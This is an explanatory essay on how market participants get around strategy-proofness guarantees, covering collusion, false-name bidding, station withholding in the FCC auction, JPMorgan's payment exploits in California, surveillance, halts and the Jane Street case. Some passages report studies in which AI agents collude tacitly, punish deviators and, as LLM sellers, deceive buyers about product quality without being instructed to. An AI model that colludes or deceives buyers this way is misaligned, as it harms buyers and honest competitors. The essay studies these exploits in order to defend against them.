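A strategy-proofness proof shows that a participant cannot gain from a false report if it acts alone, under one name, in one run of the mechanism, and has preferences that fit the model. A capable participant can therefore look for ways around these conditions instead of searching for better reports. It might work with an ally, use a second identity, buy another company or bid in a pattern that benefits it over many runs.

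### Two losers who win for nothing

Suppose Ana bids $10 for items A and B together in a VCG auction, while Ben values A at $2 and Cleo values B at $2. If everyone bids truthfully, Ana wins and pays $4. If Ben and Cleo each bid $10 instead, their bids total $20 and they win. Each pays nothing, because the other bidders' total reported value for the allocation is $10 whether or not that bidder takes part. The seller's revenue falls from $4 to zero, and the true value of the allocation falls from $10 to $4. Ausubel and Milgrom use a similar example to show that even bidders who would lose a VCG auction if everyone bid truthfully can collude profitably.

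| Gains | Cleo bids $2 | Cleo bids $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ben bids $2 | Ben $0, Cleo $0 | Ben $2, Cleo −$6 |
| Ben bids $10 | Ben −$6, Cleo $2 | Ben $2, Cleo $2 |

If only one of the two colluding bidders raises their bid to $10, that bidder pays $8 for an item worth $2. A pretest that starts from truthful bids and changes one participant's strategy at a time would therefore miss the collusion. Once both bid $10, neither gains by returning to $2, and Ana would have to pay $20 to win. Everyone's regret is zero, so the collusive bids are also an equilibrium. To find such bids, a tester would have to search over joint changes by pairs of bidders.

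Ben and Cleo don't need to know Ana's bid, because bids of $1 million each would work just as well. But they have to be sure that nobody else wants A or B separately, because if a fourth bidder offered $6 for A alone, Ben would have to pay $6.

The scheme works because Ana wants both items or neither. If she offered $5 for each item separately, Ben and Cleo would each pay $5 and lose $3. Ausubel and Milgrom report that losing bidders cannot collude profitably in a VCG auction if every bidder treats the items as substitutes. A winner can still collude with a loser, even when there is only one item. In the second-price auction where Ana, Ben and Cleo value the item at $40, $30 and $20, Ben could stay out. Ana would then pay $20 instead of $30, and she could share the $10 she saved with him.

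### One bidder with two names

If Ben wants both items and values each at $2, he can run the scheme without Cleo, so he doesn't have to trust an accomplice. He registers under two names, bids $10 for A under one and $10 for B under the other, and gets both for nothing.

A second name can also lower the price for a bidder who would have won anyway. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) gives the example of a bidder who values each of two goods at $7 and faces a rival bid of $12 for the pair. He pays $12 if he bids under one name, but only $10, or $5 for each good, if he uses two.

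Sellers also bid under false names to push up the price of their own goods. *Shill-Proof Auctions* (2024) cites an estimate that nearly 10 per cent of bidders on eBay Motors are such shills. It observes that much of auction theory leaves collusion and cheating by sellers to enforcement outside the mechanism.

AI agents make it easier to run many convincing identities. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market with 12 sellers, some of them run by a fraudster who gave each a different writing style. When buyers' reviews pushed a false seller's reputation below 0.3, the fraudster replaced it with a new name that started at 0.8. The fraudster took less than 5 per cent of revenue with three false sellers and 10 to 17 per cent with nine. Buyers also became warier, and bids per round fell from about ten to six. However, the researchers programmed the fraudster to replace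 names, so the experiment doesn't show that a language model would use this tactic on its own.

### Preferences outside the model

The VCG proof assumes that a bidder cares only about the items she gets and what she pays. Suppose Ana values an item at $40 in a second-price auction but would also lose $15 of business if Ben won it. If Ben bids $50, Ana loses $10 by outbidding him and $15 by letting him win, so bidding $40 is a mistake. If her strongest rival is instead Cleo, whose winning would not hurt Ana's business, $40 is still the right limit. Ana therefore gains from knowing who her strongest rival is.

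The proof that truthful bidding was safe in the Federal Communications Commission's incentive auction had a similar gap, because it assumed that each bidder had one television station to sell. *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* (Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues, 2025) examines how an owner of several stations could profit by keeping one out of the auction.

In their example, three stations compete for one remaining channel. One company owns two of them, worth $100 and $300 to it, and another owns the third, worth $500. The price offered to all three starts at $900 and falls.

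| | All bid truthfully | First company withholds its $300 station |
|---|---|---|
| Station that keeps a channel | The $500 station | The $300 station |
| Price paid for each of the other two | $500 | $900 |
| First company's gain | $400 + $200 = $600 | $800 |
| Second company's gain | $0 | $400 |
| Government's bill | $1,000 | $1,800 |

The withheld station takes the channel at once, so the government has to buy the other two stations at the opening price. The company gives up $200 on one station to gain $400 on the other, which leaves it $200 ahead because it owns both. If the two stations had separate owners, the first would not give up the $200 without a payment from the second.

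In the real auction, each station's price was a common base price multiplied by its "broadcast volume", a score that rose with the population the station reached and the number of stations it could interfere with. Owners therefore profited most from withholding when they kept a valuable station with a low score and sold a cheap one with a high score.

#### What the records show

Three private equity firms bought stations between 2011 and 2015, after the Commission had proposed the auction.

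| Firm | Stations bought | Price paid | Sold in the auction | Received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LocusPoint | 10 | $56 million | 2 | $15 million |
| NRJ | 15 | $245 million | 7 | $640 million |
| OTA | 23 | $79 million | 10 | $441 million |

The firms sold another 26 stations at a loss soon after the auction. Doraszelski and colleagues find this consistent with a plan to withhold some stations, and hard to reconcile with a plan simply to buy stations and resell them to the government. But the later sales are weak evidence of withholding. In their simulation of the auction, the three firms sell an average of 18.7 stations if everyone bids truthfully and 18.5 if owners withhold strategically, so the 19 stations they actually sold in the auction are consistent with both.

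The three firms' choice of stations is more suggestive. They owned 13 of the 20 stations whose withdrawal was most often essential to raising payouts in the simulation, but only 48 of the 1,368 stations that belonged to chains. Most joint ownership was unrelated to the auction.

#### What the simulation estimates

Nobody outside the companies knew what the stations were worth to them. Doraszelski and colleagues valued each station at either its annual cash flow times a multiple or the price its licence would fetch without the business, whichever was larger. They based these estimates on industry accounts and past sales, and drew 100 sets of possible values for 1,670 stations.

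They then simulated the auction separately for each of 202 local media markets. Independent stations bid truthfully, while an owner of several stations in the market could choose, for each station, whether to bid truthfully or withdraw at the opening price. The researchers ran every combination and kept those in which no owner could gain by changing its choices. This took more than five million simulated auctions for each amount of spectrum, and 23,710 processor-days for the smaller amount alone.

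| Spectrum to clear | Payouts with truthful bidding | Payouts with withholding | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 MHz, the opening target | $15.8 billion | $22.5 billion | 42.4% |
| 84 MHz, the final target | $2.5 billion | $2.8 billion | 13.5% |

The two percentages are for different targets, so they are not a range for what withholding cost the government. Independent owners gained almost as much as the others because they received the same higher base prices. At the final target, owners needed to withhold only about 29 of the 498 stations whose owner had another in the same market.

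Simulated payouts are $2.8 billion, far below the $10.1 billion the government actually paid. Much of the gap arises because the simulation includes every eligible station, but only 54 per cent took part. With the actual participants, simulated payouts rise to $4.8 billion. Withholding then adds about $420 million instead of $330 million, but the percentage increase drops to 9.8.

Doraszelski and colleagues think their main results understate the effect, partly because they ignore owners with stations in neighbouring markets. When they let NRJ coordinate its two Philadelphia stations with one in Harrisburg, payouts in Philadelphia rose by another 6.3 per cent. Their results are good evidence that the rules left owners a profitable strategy, but much weaker evidence of how much owners actually gained from it, because the value estimates are too noisy to compare with individual stations' bids.

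Doraszelski and colleagues also tested a rule requiring an owner who withholds a station to withhold all of its stations with higher broadcast volumes as well, so that it could no longer keep a minor station out to raise the price of a major one. This cut the increase in payouts from 42.4 to 4.6 per cent at the opening target and from 13.5 to 3.9 per cent at the final one. The simulation let owners adjust their bids to the new rule but not their holdings, although investors who knew of the rule in advance might have bought different stations. The researchers also set aside whether the Commission could legally have imposed the rule.

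### When the same participants meet again

Suppose Ana and Ben are the only bidders in a daily second-price auction for an item worth $40 to each. If they bid truthfully, the winner pays $40 and gains nothing. If they take turns staying out, the winner pays nothing, so each gains $20 a day on average. Truthful bidding is still a dominant strategy in each day's auction, but the proof does not cover how today's bid affects what a rival does tomorrow.

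Learning agents can arrive at collusive arrangements without communicating. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) cites 2020 work by Calvano and colleagues, whose pricing agents sustained profits above the competitive level. When the experimenters forced one agent to cut its price, the other retaliated for a while and then gradually returned to high prices. In August 2026, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou reported similar temporary punishment in some configurations of a simulated electricity market.

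In an October 2026 study by Koulouris and Campajola, two traders must each sell 100 units of the same asset over ten periods. Every sale lowers the price for both. Each trader would like to sell before the other pushes the price down, but if both rush, both do worse. The researchers trained ten pairs of agents, which could see past prices and their own trades but not each other's. In all ten pairs, both agents sold more slowly at first than in the Nash equilibrium of the ten-period game and ended with lower costs. Their costs were still slightly higher than if they had cooperated fully by selling ten units each per period.

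To test whether the agents punished deviations, the researchers trained a new agent against a fixed schedule of the original agents' average trades. The new agent found a more profitable schedule. The researchers then forced one of the original agents to make the first trade of that schedule, after which it returned to its learned strategy. The other agent sold faster in periods two to five, which lowered the price while the deviator still had units to sell. In all 10,000 paired tests, the deviator lost more from this response than it would have gained without it.

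The response cost the punishing agent almost nothing on average. The researchers also found nearby schedules that would have earned the agent more and hurt the deviator less, which counts against the idea that the agent was simply maximizing its own earnings given the lower price.

This experiment shows how regret can mislead a tester. If she replays the other agent's trades as a fixed list, the deviation looks profitable, and she may expect competition to break up the arrangement. But the same deviation loses money when the other agent can react to it as its strategy dictates. Low regret in a repeated market is therefore compatible with collusion.

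Koulouris and Campajola tested only one deviation, in a market with two traders and almost no random price movement. An agent trained against the punishing strategy might find a profitable deviation. With more traders or more random price movement, deviations would also be harder to detect from the price.

AI sellers don't always keep prices high, either. Karten and colleagues simulated a year of competition among five shops, all run by copies of the same language model. With Gemini 3 Flash, 87 per cent of the shops went bankrupt, and with GPT 5.4, 67 per cent did, many after undercutting one another to below cost. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, every shop survived, and prices averaged 1.94 times the unit cost. There were only three runs per model, but the outcomes differed widely under the same market rules.

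#### First-price and second-price rules

None of these experiments compares first-price with second-price auctions, so they don't show which rule better resists learned collusion. In theory, a deliberate cartel is easier to sustain under second-price rules. In a second-price auction, Ana can bid her full $40 on her day in the example and still pay nothing. If Ben breaks the agreement by outbidding her, he has to pay $40 and gains nothing. In a first-price auction, Ana has to bid low to profit from her turn. If she bids $1, Ben can take the item for $2 and gain $38.

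*Bidder collusion* (2006) proves more generally that a cartel that cannot control its members' bids can eliminate all competition among them in a second-price auction, but not in a first-price one. This result may not carry over to learning agents, which have no agreement to keep and must reach low bids by trial and error. The auction rule that best protects an agreement may not be the one that makes low bids easiest to learn.

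### Stronger guarantees and what they cost

A mechanism is weakly group strategy-proof if no group can make every member strictly better off by deviating together from truthful reports. VCG fails this test, as Ben and Cleo showed. The descending clock auction passes it when each bidder has one station to sell. Even then, the guarantee doesn't cover groups whose members pay one another, since a member who loses in the auction may gain overall.

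A mechanism is false-name-proof if a participant can never do better than to report truthfully under a single name. Yokoo and colleagues note that neither guarantee implies the other. They also prove that no false-name-proof auction of packages can always choose the most valuable allocation. The argument works with Ana's bid of $10 for the pair:

- Suppose Ben values only A and Cleo only B, at $9 each. They should win. Ben should also win if his value were $1.01, and he would then pay at most $1.01. His price cannot depend on his own report, so he pays at most $1.01 when his value is $9 too. The same goes for Cleo.
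- A single bidder who values each item at $9 could enter under two names and pay at most $2.02 in total. To remove the temptation, the auction must charge him no more than that under one name.
- A bidder who values each item at $2 should lose to Ana. But he can claim to value each at $9, get both for at most $2.02 and gain at least $1.98. Truthful bidding is therefore not safe after all.

The designer has to give up some value to prevent this. For example, she could sell A and B only as a pair in a second-price auction, where a second name can't help a bidder. But if Ben and Cleo value their items at $9 each, Ana wins the pair, and the allocation is worth $10 instead of $18.

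The loss can grow with the number of items. *False-Name Bidding and Economic Efficiency in Combinatorial Auctions* (Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta, 2014) cites a proof that, under a technical condition, every false-name-proof mechanism for m items sometimes achieves at most 2/(m + 1) of the best total value. With eight items, that is about 22 per cent.

Ausubel and Milgrom show that, when bidders' values can vary widely enough, VCG is the only strategy-proof mechanism that always finds the best allocation and neither charges nor pays losing bidders. A designer who wants to stop losers from colluding as Ben and Cleo did must therefore give up one of those properties.

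Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta argue that a designer who cares mainly about total value may do better to keep VCG and tolerate false names. Suppose that owning more items never makes another item more than α times as valuable to a bidder. If nobody bids in a way that risks a loss, every equilibrium achieves at least 1/(1 + α) of the best total value (half when α is 1, an eighth when α is 7), however many bidders use false names. The guarantee does not cover revenue. It also gives no protection in the example with Ana, because A is worth nothing to her on its own and $10 once she has B, so no finite α applies.

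## Watching, halting and changing a market after launch

Collusion, false names and withheld stations all fall outside a strategy-proofness proof, and a designer cannot list everything else that does. After launch, however, she can watch who is making money, halt trading and change the rules, which limits the cost of an exploit that nobody foresaw. If the exploit never earns more than a certain amount a day,

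loss ≤ gain per day × (days to detect + days to stop)

Suppose an exploit earns $200,000 a day and the designer takes 30 days to detect it. If she then needs 60 days to change the rule, the loss is at most $18 million. If she can instead halt the affected part of the market in one day, the loss is at most $6.2 million. A faster halt would save little more, because detection accounts for 30 of the 31 days. Cutting detection to 10 days would reduce the maximum loss to $2.2 million.

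The gain per day has to include everyone who uses the exploit, so it rises if other participants copy the first exploiter. The formula includes only what the exploiters take. Other participants may lose more than that if the exploit distorts prices or drives out honest sellers, but the designer may later recover some of the money. A staged launch limits the loss by capping the gain per day while the market is new.

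### Looking for patterns and looking for profits

Market surveillance uses bids, trades and payments to produce alerts for people to investigate. Some alerts flag known patterns, such as spoofing, in which a trader places orders she intends to cancel to move the price. These alerts can be precise, but they cannot detect an exploit that nobody has described. Others flag profits that the monitor cannot explain, such as when a power plant suddenly earns far more than similar plants. They can catch a new exploit, but they also flag participants who are good at their business. They can miss an exploit in which a participant loses money in one market and makes it back in another, unless the monitor sees both.

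False alarms limit how sensitive the alerts can be. Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 honest participants every day, and each check has a one in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm. That produces about 30 false alarms a month. If each takes an analyst a week to clear, the monitor needs about seven analysts to investigate honest participants.

She can raise the threshold, but participants may then learn to stay below it. An exploit that earns $5,000 a day unnoticed for ten years costs $18.25 million, slightly more than the $200,000-a-day exploit that took 90 days to detect and stop. A participant could also spread the gains over several accounts. The monitor can make this harder by keeping her thresholds secret, changing them at random and adding up gains across accounts with the same owner.

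### How JPMorgan exploited a payment rule

In September 2010, a JPMorgan subsidiary that sold the output of power plants began using a new bidding strategy in California. *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), from the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), sets out the facts that the company later admitted.

California's grid operator, CAISO, buys electricity a day ahead and again shortly before delivery. A running gas plant cannot go below a minimum output, so CAISO guarantees to cover its cost of running at that level and pays the difference if market revenue falls short. The rules let owners state a cost of up to twice the plant's estimated actual cost.

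One of JPMorgan's plants had a minimum output of 91 megawatts and a maximum of about 225. JPMorgan stated a cost of $8,199 an hour for the minimum, or about $90 per megawatt-hour, when market prices averaged $30 to $35. To get the plant chosen anyway, JPMorgan bid −$30 per megawatt-hour for the remaining output, offering to pay CAISO to take the power. This brought its average asking price for the full 225 megawatts below $19 per megawatt-hour.

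CAISO's software often responded by scheduling such plants at high output. Shortly before delivery, JPMorgan bid slightly above the expected market price to buy the extra power back, and CAISO told the plant to run at its minimum. In calculating the top-up, CAISO multiplied the plant's day-ahead revenue by the share of the scheduled energy above the minimum that the plant had delivered:

share counted = (energy delivered − minimum) / (energy scheduled − minimum)

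For a plant scheduled at 225 megawatts and running at 91, the share is (91 − 91)/(225 − 91) = 0. CAISO therefore counted none of this revenue and covered the full stated cost, while JPMorgan kept the revenue as well. The figures for another of its plants on 22 September 2010 show the effect:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Day-ahead sales | $143,930 |
| Cost of buying power back | −$71,968 |
| Gas and operating costs | −$106,567 |
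| Result at market prices | −$34,605 |
| Top-up payment | $159,987 |
| Profit | $125,382 |

The exploited rule came out of a pretest. CAISO's *Tariff Revision and Request for Expedited Treatment* (2011) explains that the original design counted revenue for all scheduled energy, whether or not it was delivered. Before the market opened in April 2009, testing and simulation showed that this could leave some plants underpaid, so CAISO switched to counting revenue only for delivered energy, which made it possible for plants to be overpaid.

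JPMorgan spent the first eight months of 2010 trying different ways of bidding two plants in the live market, and lost money on them. FERC's enforcement staff concluded that the company could usually predict which bids CAISO would accept by watching how CAISO's software responded to its tests.

#### Five months to find the plants

In January 2011, CAISO noticed that top-up payments for December had reached $16 million, up from a previous monthly range of $5 million to $11 million. In mid-February its monitors found that several plants were receiving abnormally large payments, but they did not work out the exploit behind them until March.

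Monitoring the market's total cost would not have revealed the exploit. CAISO estimated that it produced $57 million in overpayments from August 2010 to February 2011, which was 43 per cent of all top-up payments in those months but less than 1 per cent of a $9 billion market. A check on individual plants could have caught it much sooner. On 22 September, two weeks after the strategy began, the plant in the table received a top-up 50 per cent larger than its total spending on gas and operations. The right check is easier to choose in hindsight, but even before launch a designer could think of comparing a subsidy with the cost it is meant to cover.

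The two plants that JPMorgan started with received $34.6 million in top-ups between 8 September and 10 March, or about $188,000 a day. CAISO took about 160 days to identify the plants and another 39 to get a new rule into force. At that average rate, the formula gives a cost of about $37 million for those two plants. If CAISO had identified them within 30 days and still taken 39 days to change the rule, the cost would have been about $13 million.

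#### The first new rule and the next exploits

CAISO has to file changes to its market rules with FERC, normally with 60 days' notice, which FERC can waive for good cause. On 21 March 2011, CAISO filed a proposal to count revenue from all scheduled energy above the minimum whenever a plant's output was cut below its schedule. It corrected the filing on 25 March. FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2011) approved the change on 4 May, with effect from 26 March. At the earlier rate, another 60 days of the old rule would have cost about $11 million for the two plants.

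The new rule stopped one strategy, but FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions and Order of Non-Public, Formal Investigation* (2011) records CAISO's finding that bidders for some of the same plants soon switched to other strategies. CAISO's software planned one day at a time. JPMorgan bid −$30 for the last hours of a day, so the software scheduled its plants at high output. The next day it asked $999 for the hours from midnight to 2 a.m., when the market price was about $12. These plants cannot cut their output instantly, so CAISO had to buy their power at $999 while they slowed down. CAISO put the extra payments at more than $100,000 a day for each of several plants.

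JPMorgan also charged CAISO $1 for standby services that its plants could provide only at high output. It then asked such a high price for energy that CAISO's software cut the plants to their minimum output. To get the services it had bought, CAISO had to order the plants back up by hand and pay $999 for the energy. CAISO attributed $3.6 million to such orders during 24 hours spread over five days, or $150,000 an hour. It filed another rule change on 22 June, which took effect the next day.

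FERC's staff eventually investigated 12 strategies, ten of which began during the investigation. The California and Midwest grid operators made five urgent rule filings in response. Similarly, Eurisko won a second tournament after the organisers changed the rules. The loss formula applies to each exploit separately, so a participant who keeps finding new ones can cause a much larger total loss than the formula gives for any one exploit.

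Two attempts in the Midwest failed. In October 2010, JPMorgan learned that the operator had scheduled one of its plants for the last four hours of a Sunday. It then raised the plant's stated minimum running time from 4 to 20 hours and most of Monday's prices from $80 to $1,000. The operator's software would have paid about $2.5 million for electricity that took $123,000 of gas to produce, but an employee overrode it. On one day in February 2011, JPMorgan alternated high and low bids from hour to hour to get top-ups while a plant was speeding up and slowing down. The Midwest rules already excluded top-ups for those periods, and the company lost $139,000 that day. California adopted a similar exclusion in June, so its designers might have avoided some of the trouble by comparing their rules with other markets' rules.

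#### Penalties, refunds and honest generators

CAISO's rules allowed both the very low bids and the high stated costs that JPMorgan combined. FERC could still act because it has a general rule against manipulation. It chose not to list forbidden acts in that rule because it thought no list could be complete. This helps with exploits that nobody foresaw. However, FERC has to show intent, which would probably be harder if a firm's software had found the same bids by trial and error and nobody at the firm understood why they were profitable.

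In November 2012, FERC also suspended the company's right to sell electricity at market prices for six months, because it had made statements that broke FERC's rules. FERC's *Order Granting Clarification* (2013) dates the start of the suspension to 1 April 2013, four and a half months after the decision. Even a halt aimed at a single participant can therefore take months to begin.

In the July 2013 settlement, JPMorgan neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules. It gave up $125 million in alleged profits and paid a $285 million penalty, which together came to about 3.3 times the alleged profits. At that ratio, a participant who cares only about average profit would still gain from an exploit if the chance of being caught were below about 30 per cent. Detection may have prevented a far larger loss, since an optimistic internal projection from October 2010 showed profits of $1.5 billion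 to $2.0 billion by 2018 if the strategy kept working.

CAISO also wanted to recalculate past top-ups, which raised the question of what it owed to companies that had relied on the old calculation. CAISO (2011) acknowledged that this would affect many participants. Calpine, another generator, objected that CAISO was misapplying the rules in force at the time. In June 2013, FERC conditionally allowed the recalculation for the whole period from April 2009 to March 2011. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Grants CAISO's Request for Declaratory Order* (2013) put the expected refunds at $52 million.

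New rules can hurt honest participants too. CAISO tested part of its June change on bids from 2010, before anyone used the overnight strategy, and found that it would have reduced payments to only nine plants, by a total of $88,000. That is small compared with the exploit, which could cost more in a day at a single plant. NRG, another generator, supported the changes but objected to a new power to limit prices when CAISO manually orders plants up. It argued that a plant could become unable to provide its standby services even if its owner had not bid strategically. CAISO replied that a software update would prevent such cases.

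CAISO filed the June change before consulting participants because it was urgent. A designer in a hurry may also skip the pretest, even though the exploited rule in this case was itself a late correction. While she waits for approval, she could at least run the existing simulation on the new rule and let its agents search for new exploits.

### Automatic halts

An automatic halt stops trading when a measurement, usually a price, crosses a preset limit. On US stock exchanges, all trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent, except late in the day. A fall of 20 per cent closes the market until the next day. Individual stocks have their own limits, set around their average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the limits are 5 per cent above and below that average during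 most of the day. If the price stays at a limit for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

In March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread, the S&P 500 reached the 7 per cent limit on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. On the first three days it closed below the level at which trading had stopped, and on the 16th it closed down 12 per cent. It never reached the 13 per cent limit during the trading day. These figures cannot show whether the halts helped, because nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without them.

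China's experience in January 2016 suggests that a halt can make a fall worse. Its rules stopped trading for 15 minutes when a major index moved 5 per cent and closed the market for the day at 7 per cent. On 4 January, the first trading day under the new rules, the index fell through both limits. On 7 January it did so again within half an hour of the opening, and regulators suspended the rules that evening. The limits were only two percentage points apart, so investors who feared being unable to sell had a reason to sell as soon as trading resumed.

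Economists call this the magnet effect, because prices seem to be drawn towards the limit. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994, and later empirical evidence on the effect's strength is mixed. Participants who can predict a halt well might strengthen the effect by selling earlier. A participant who would profit from a halt, for example because it stops rivals from trading, might also deliberately push the price to the limit.

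JPMorgan's first strategy would probably not have triggered a halt based on market prices, because the profit came from a separate payment and average prices looked ordinary. A designer can instead apply the limit to the payments. For instance, CAISO could have held back any top-up that exceeded a plant's estimated costs until somebody had reviewed it. Honest plant owners would sometimes have waited for their money, but the rest of the market would have kept running.

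### Jane Street and a disputed profit

Stopping a participant quickly is much easier than establishing what it did. On 3 July 2025, India's market regulator, SEBI, temporarily barred the US trading firm Jane Street from its securities markets. SEBI alleged that on certain mornings the firm had bought large quantities of bank shares and futures to push up the Bank Nifty index, while building up positions in index options that would pay off if the index fell. SEBI put the unlawful gains at about ₹48.4 billion.

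The alleged scheme would be hard to see in any one market. According to The New Indian Express' *SAT postpones Jane Street hearing to Feb '25* (2026), SEBI found that between January 2023 and March 2025 Jane Street made ₹44,358 crore on index options and lost ₹7,687 crore on shares and futures. A monitor who looked only at the shares would have seen a firm losing money. SEBI alleges manipulation on 21 days when options expired, and the alleged unlawful gains are only about 13 per cent of the net total.

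Jane Street denies the allegations. Tiwari reports in *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* that the firm describes its trades as conventional index arbitrage, which means profiting from differences between the price of an index and the prices of the shares in it. Its lawyers also say the bank shares sometimes moved in the opposite direction to its positions.

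India's National Stock Exchange had already reviewed Jane Street's trading in November 2024, and SEBI's own surveillance department did so in December. Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street ‘manipulation’ case on 21 October* reports that neither found proof that the firm's trades had moved the index to benefit its options, and that both recommended no further action. According to The New Indian Express' *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, the firm's lawyer said that neither review had found evidence of manipulation in 48 of the 53 periods examined.

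That 48 out of 53 is weaker support than it sounds, because a scheme confined to a few days would leave most periods clean. It also doesn't show what the reviewers saw in the other five. The reviews covered trading only up to April 2024, while SEBI's order extended to March 2025, so different data may explain part of the disagreement. But the reviewers knew the firm's trades in detail and still recommended closing the matter. So it can be hard to tell manipulation from arbitrage even with full access to the records.

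SEBI lifted the bar about two weeks after imposing it, once Jane Street had deposited the disputed sum in an escrow account. In September 2025, an appeals tribunal paused SEBI's hearings with the firm, which was asking for more of the regulator's documents (Telegraph India, *SAT halts Jane Street hearing, seeks Sebi's reply on withheld documents*). The tribunal reserved its decision on that request on 21 October 2026 (Tiwari, 2026, *Jane Street appeal*). More than 15 months after the bar, there was still no ruling on whether the firm had manipulated the market.

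The deposit protects investors during this delay, because the money will be there if SEBI wins. If Jane Street wins, it will have gone without the money for a long time. At an interest rate of 6 per cent, this would cost the firm about ₹290 crore a year, less any interest the account pays.

### Ratings that arrive too late

Online marketplaces leave much of their monitoring to customers, whose ratings warn other buyers about dishonest sellers. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulates such a marketplace with copies of GPT-4o as buyers and sellers. In each round, a seller chooses the quality of its products and the quality it advertises. The price depends only on the advertised quality, and buyers learn the actual quality after paying.

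Ratings become visible only after a set number of rounds, so buyers in the earliest rounds know nothing about any seller's honesty. Suppose a good product costs $6 to make, a poor one costs $2, and anything advertised as good sells for $10. An honest seller earns $4 per unit and a dishonest one earns $8. If ratings take three rounds to appear, a seller who lies about 20 units a round gains an extra $240 before any buyer sees a bad rating. This calculation uses the loss formula, with time measured in rounds instead of days.

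Lei and colleagues report that sellers exploited weaknesses in the reputation system without being told to. The paper cites similar behaviour by human sellers on eBay, whose negative feedback rose by 44 per cent before they left the site, when they no longer needed a good reputation. A seller who keeps changing names, like the fraudster in Karten and colleagues' used-car market, could repeatedly return to the unrated early rounds.

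In another version of the marketplace, sellers could attach a warrant to a product by depositing money in escrow. A buyer could pay a fee to challenge the product's advertised quality, and received the deposit if the seller had lied. For each unit sold,

seller's profit = price − production cost − deposit lost to a successful challenge

With a deposit of $6, a dishonest seller in the example earns $8 if nobody challenges the product and $2 if somebody does. Lying pays less on average than honesty if buyers challenge more than two-thirds of such products. Buyers have a reason to challenge as long as the deposit is larger than the fee. The warrants reduced deception in the simulation without requiring the platform to detect anything.

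All the agents ran on one model from 2024, so the results may not carry over to more capable sellers. They might look for products whose faults buyers cannot prove, because a deposit deters only lies that somebody can verify.

### Regulators and AI traders

Financial regulators have so far mostly relied on rules that predate today's AI systems. Since 2018, the European Union has required firms that trade by algorithm to test their software and to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once in an emergency. The tests check whether the software works properly and whether it might disrupt the market, so they might not reveal that it had learned to exploit a payment rule.

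In December 2024, staff of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees derivatives markets, reminded firms that their existing obligations still apply when they use AI. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI. In June 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission withdrew a 2023 proposal on predictive software. That proposal concerned conflicts of interest between firms and their customers, not trading strategies. The International Organization of Securities Commissions, which brings national regulators together but cannot impose rules on them, published a consultation report on AI in capital markets in March 2025. The risks it listed included malicious use and dependence on a small number of outside suppliers.

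If many firms use the same model because there are only a few suppliers, they may find the same exploit at about the same time. The gain per day in the loss formula could then be many times what one participant could take. Surveillance that compares each firm with its rivals could also fail, because the firms would all look equally profitable.

### Harms that are too fast or cannot be undone

The loss formula is useful only if an exploit earns money gradually. Someone who finds a flaw in a smart contract may be able to empty it in a single transaction. The first day's gain is then everything the contract holds, and detecting the theft an hour later does not reduce it. Ordinary markets can also move too fast for people to respond. In August 2012, faulty software at the US broker Knight Capital cost the firm about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes, or nearly $10 million a minute. At that rate,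 a halt after five minutes would still allow a loss of almost $50 million. The designer needs limits that act before a trade goes through, such as a maximum order size or a cap on withdrawals per hour.

The designer of a one-off auction has no later rounds to correct. If she discovers after a spectrum sale that one bidder used an exploit, the winners may already have built networks on their licences, and the losers may have changed their plans. A fine can take away the bidder's profit but cannot easily restore the allocation that honest bidding would have produced. A school place is similarly hard to reassign after a year of classes. Proofs and computed bounds are most useful in these markets because they apply before anyone bids.

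Some damage in continuous markets is also permanent. FERC's staff found that JPMorgan's bids had displaced other generators and changed market prices. Refunding top-up payments does not establish what each generator would otherwise have sold. CAISO also said that its steps to avoid the inflated payments had reduced reliability. If such a step contributed to a blackout, no later recalculation could undo the blackout.

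The designer can make some losses reversible by delaying payment. If she holds each seller's money for 30 days and detects an exploit in that time, she can cancel the payments before they leave the market. At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, the delay costs honest sellers about 0.4 per cent of what they are owed. A large generator could probably bear the delay, but a small seller that needs the money to buy its next stock might not. The delay also doesn't protect against an exploit that takes longer than 30 days to find, and CAISO needed about 160 days just to identify the plants.
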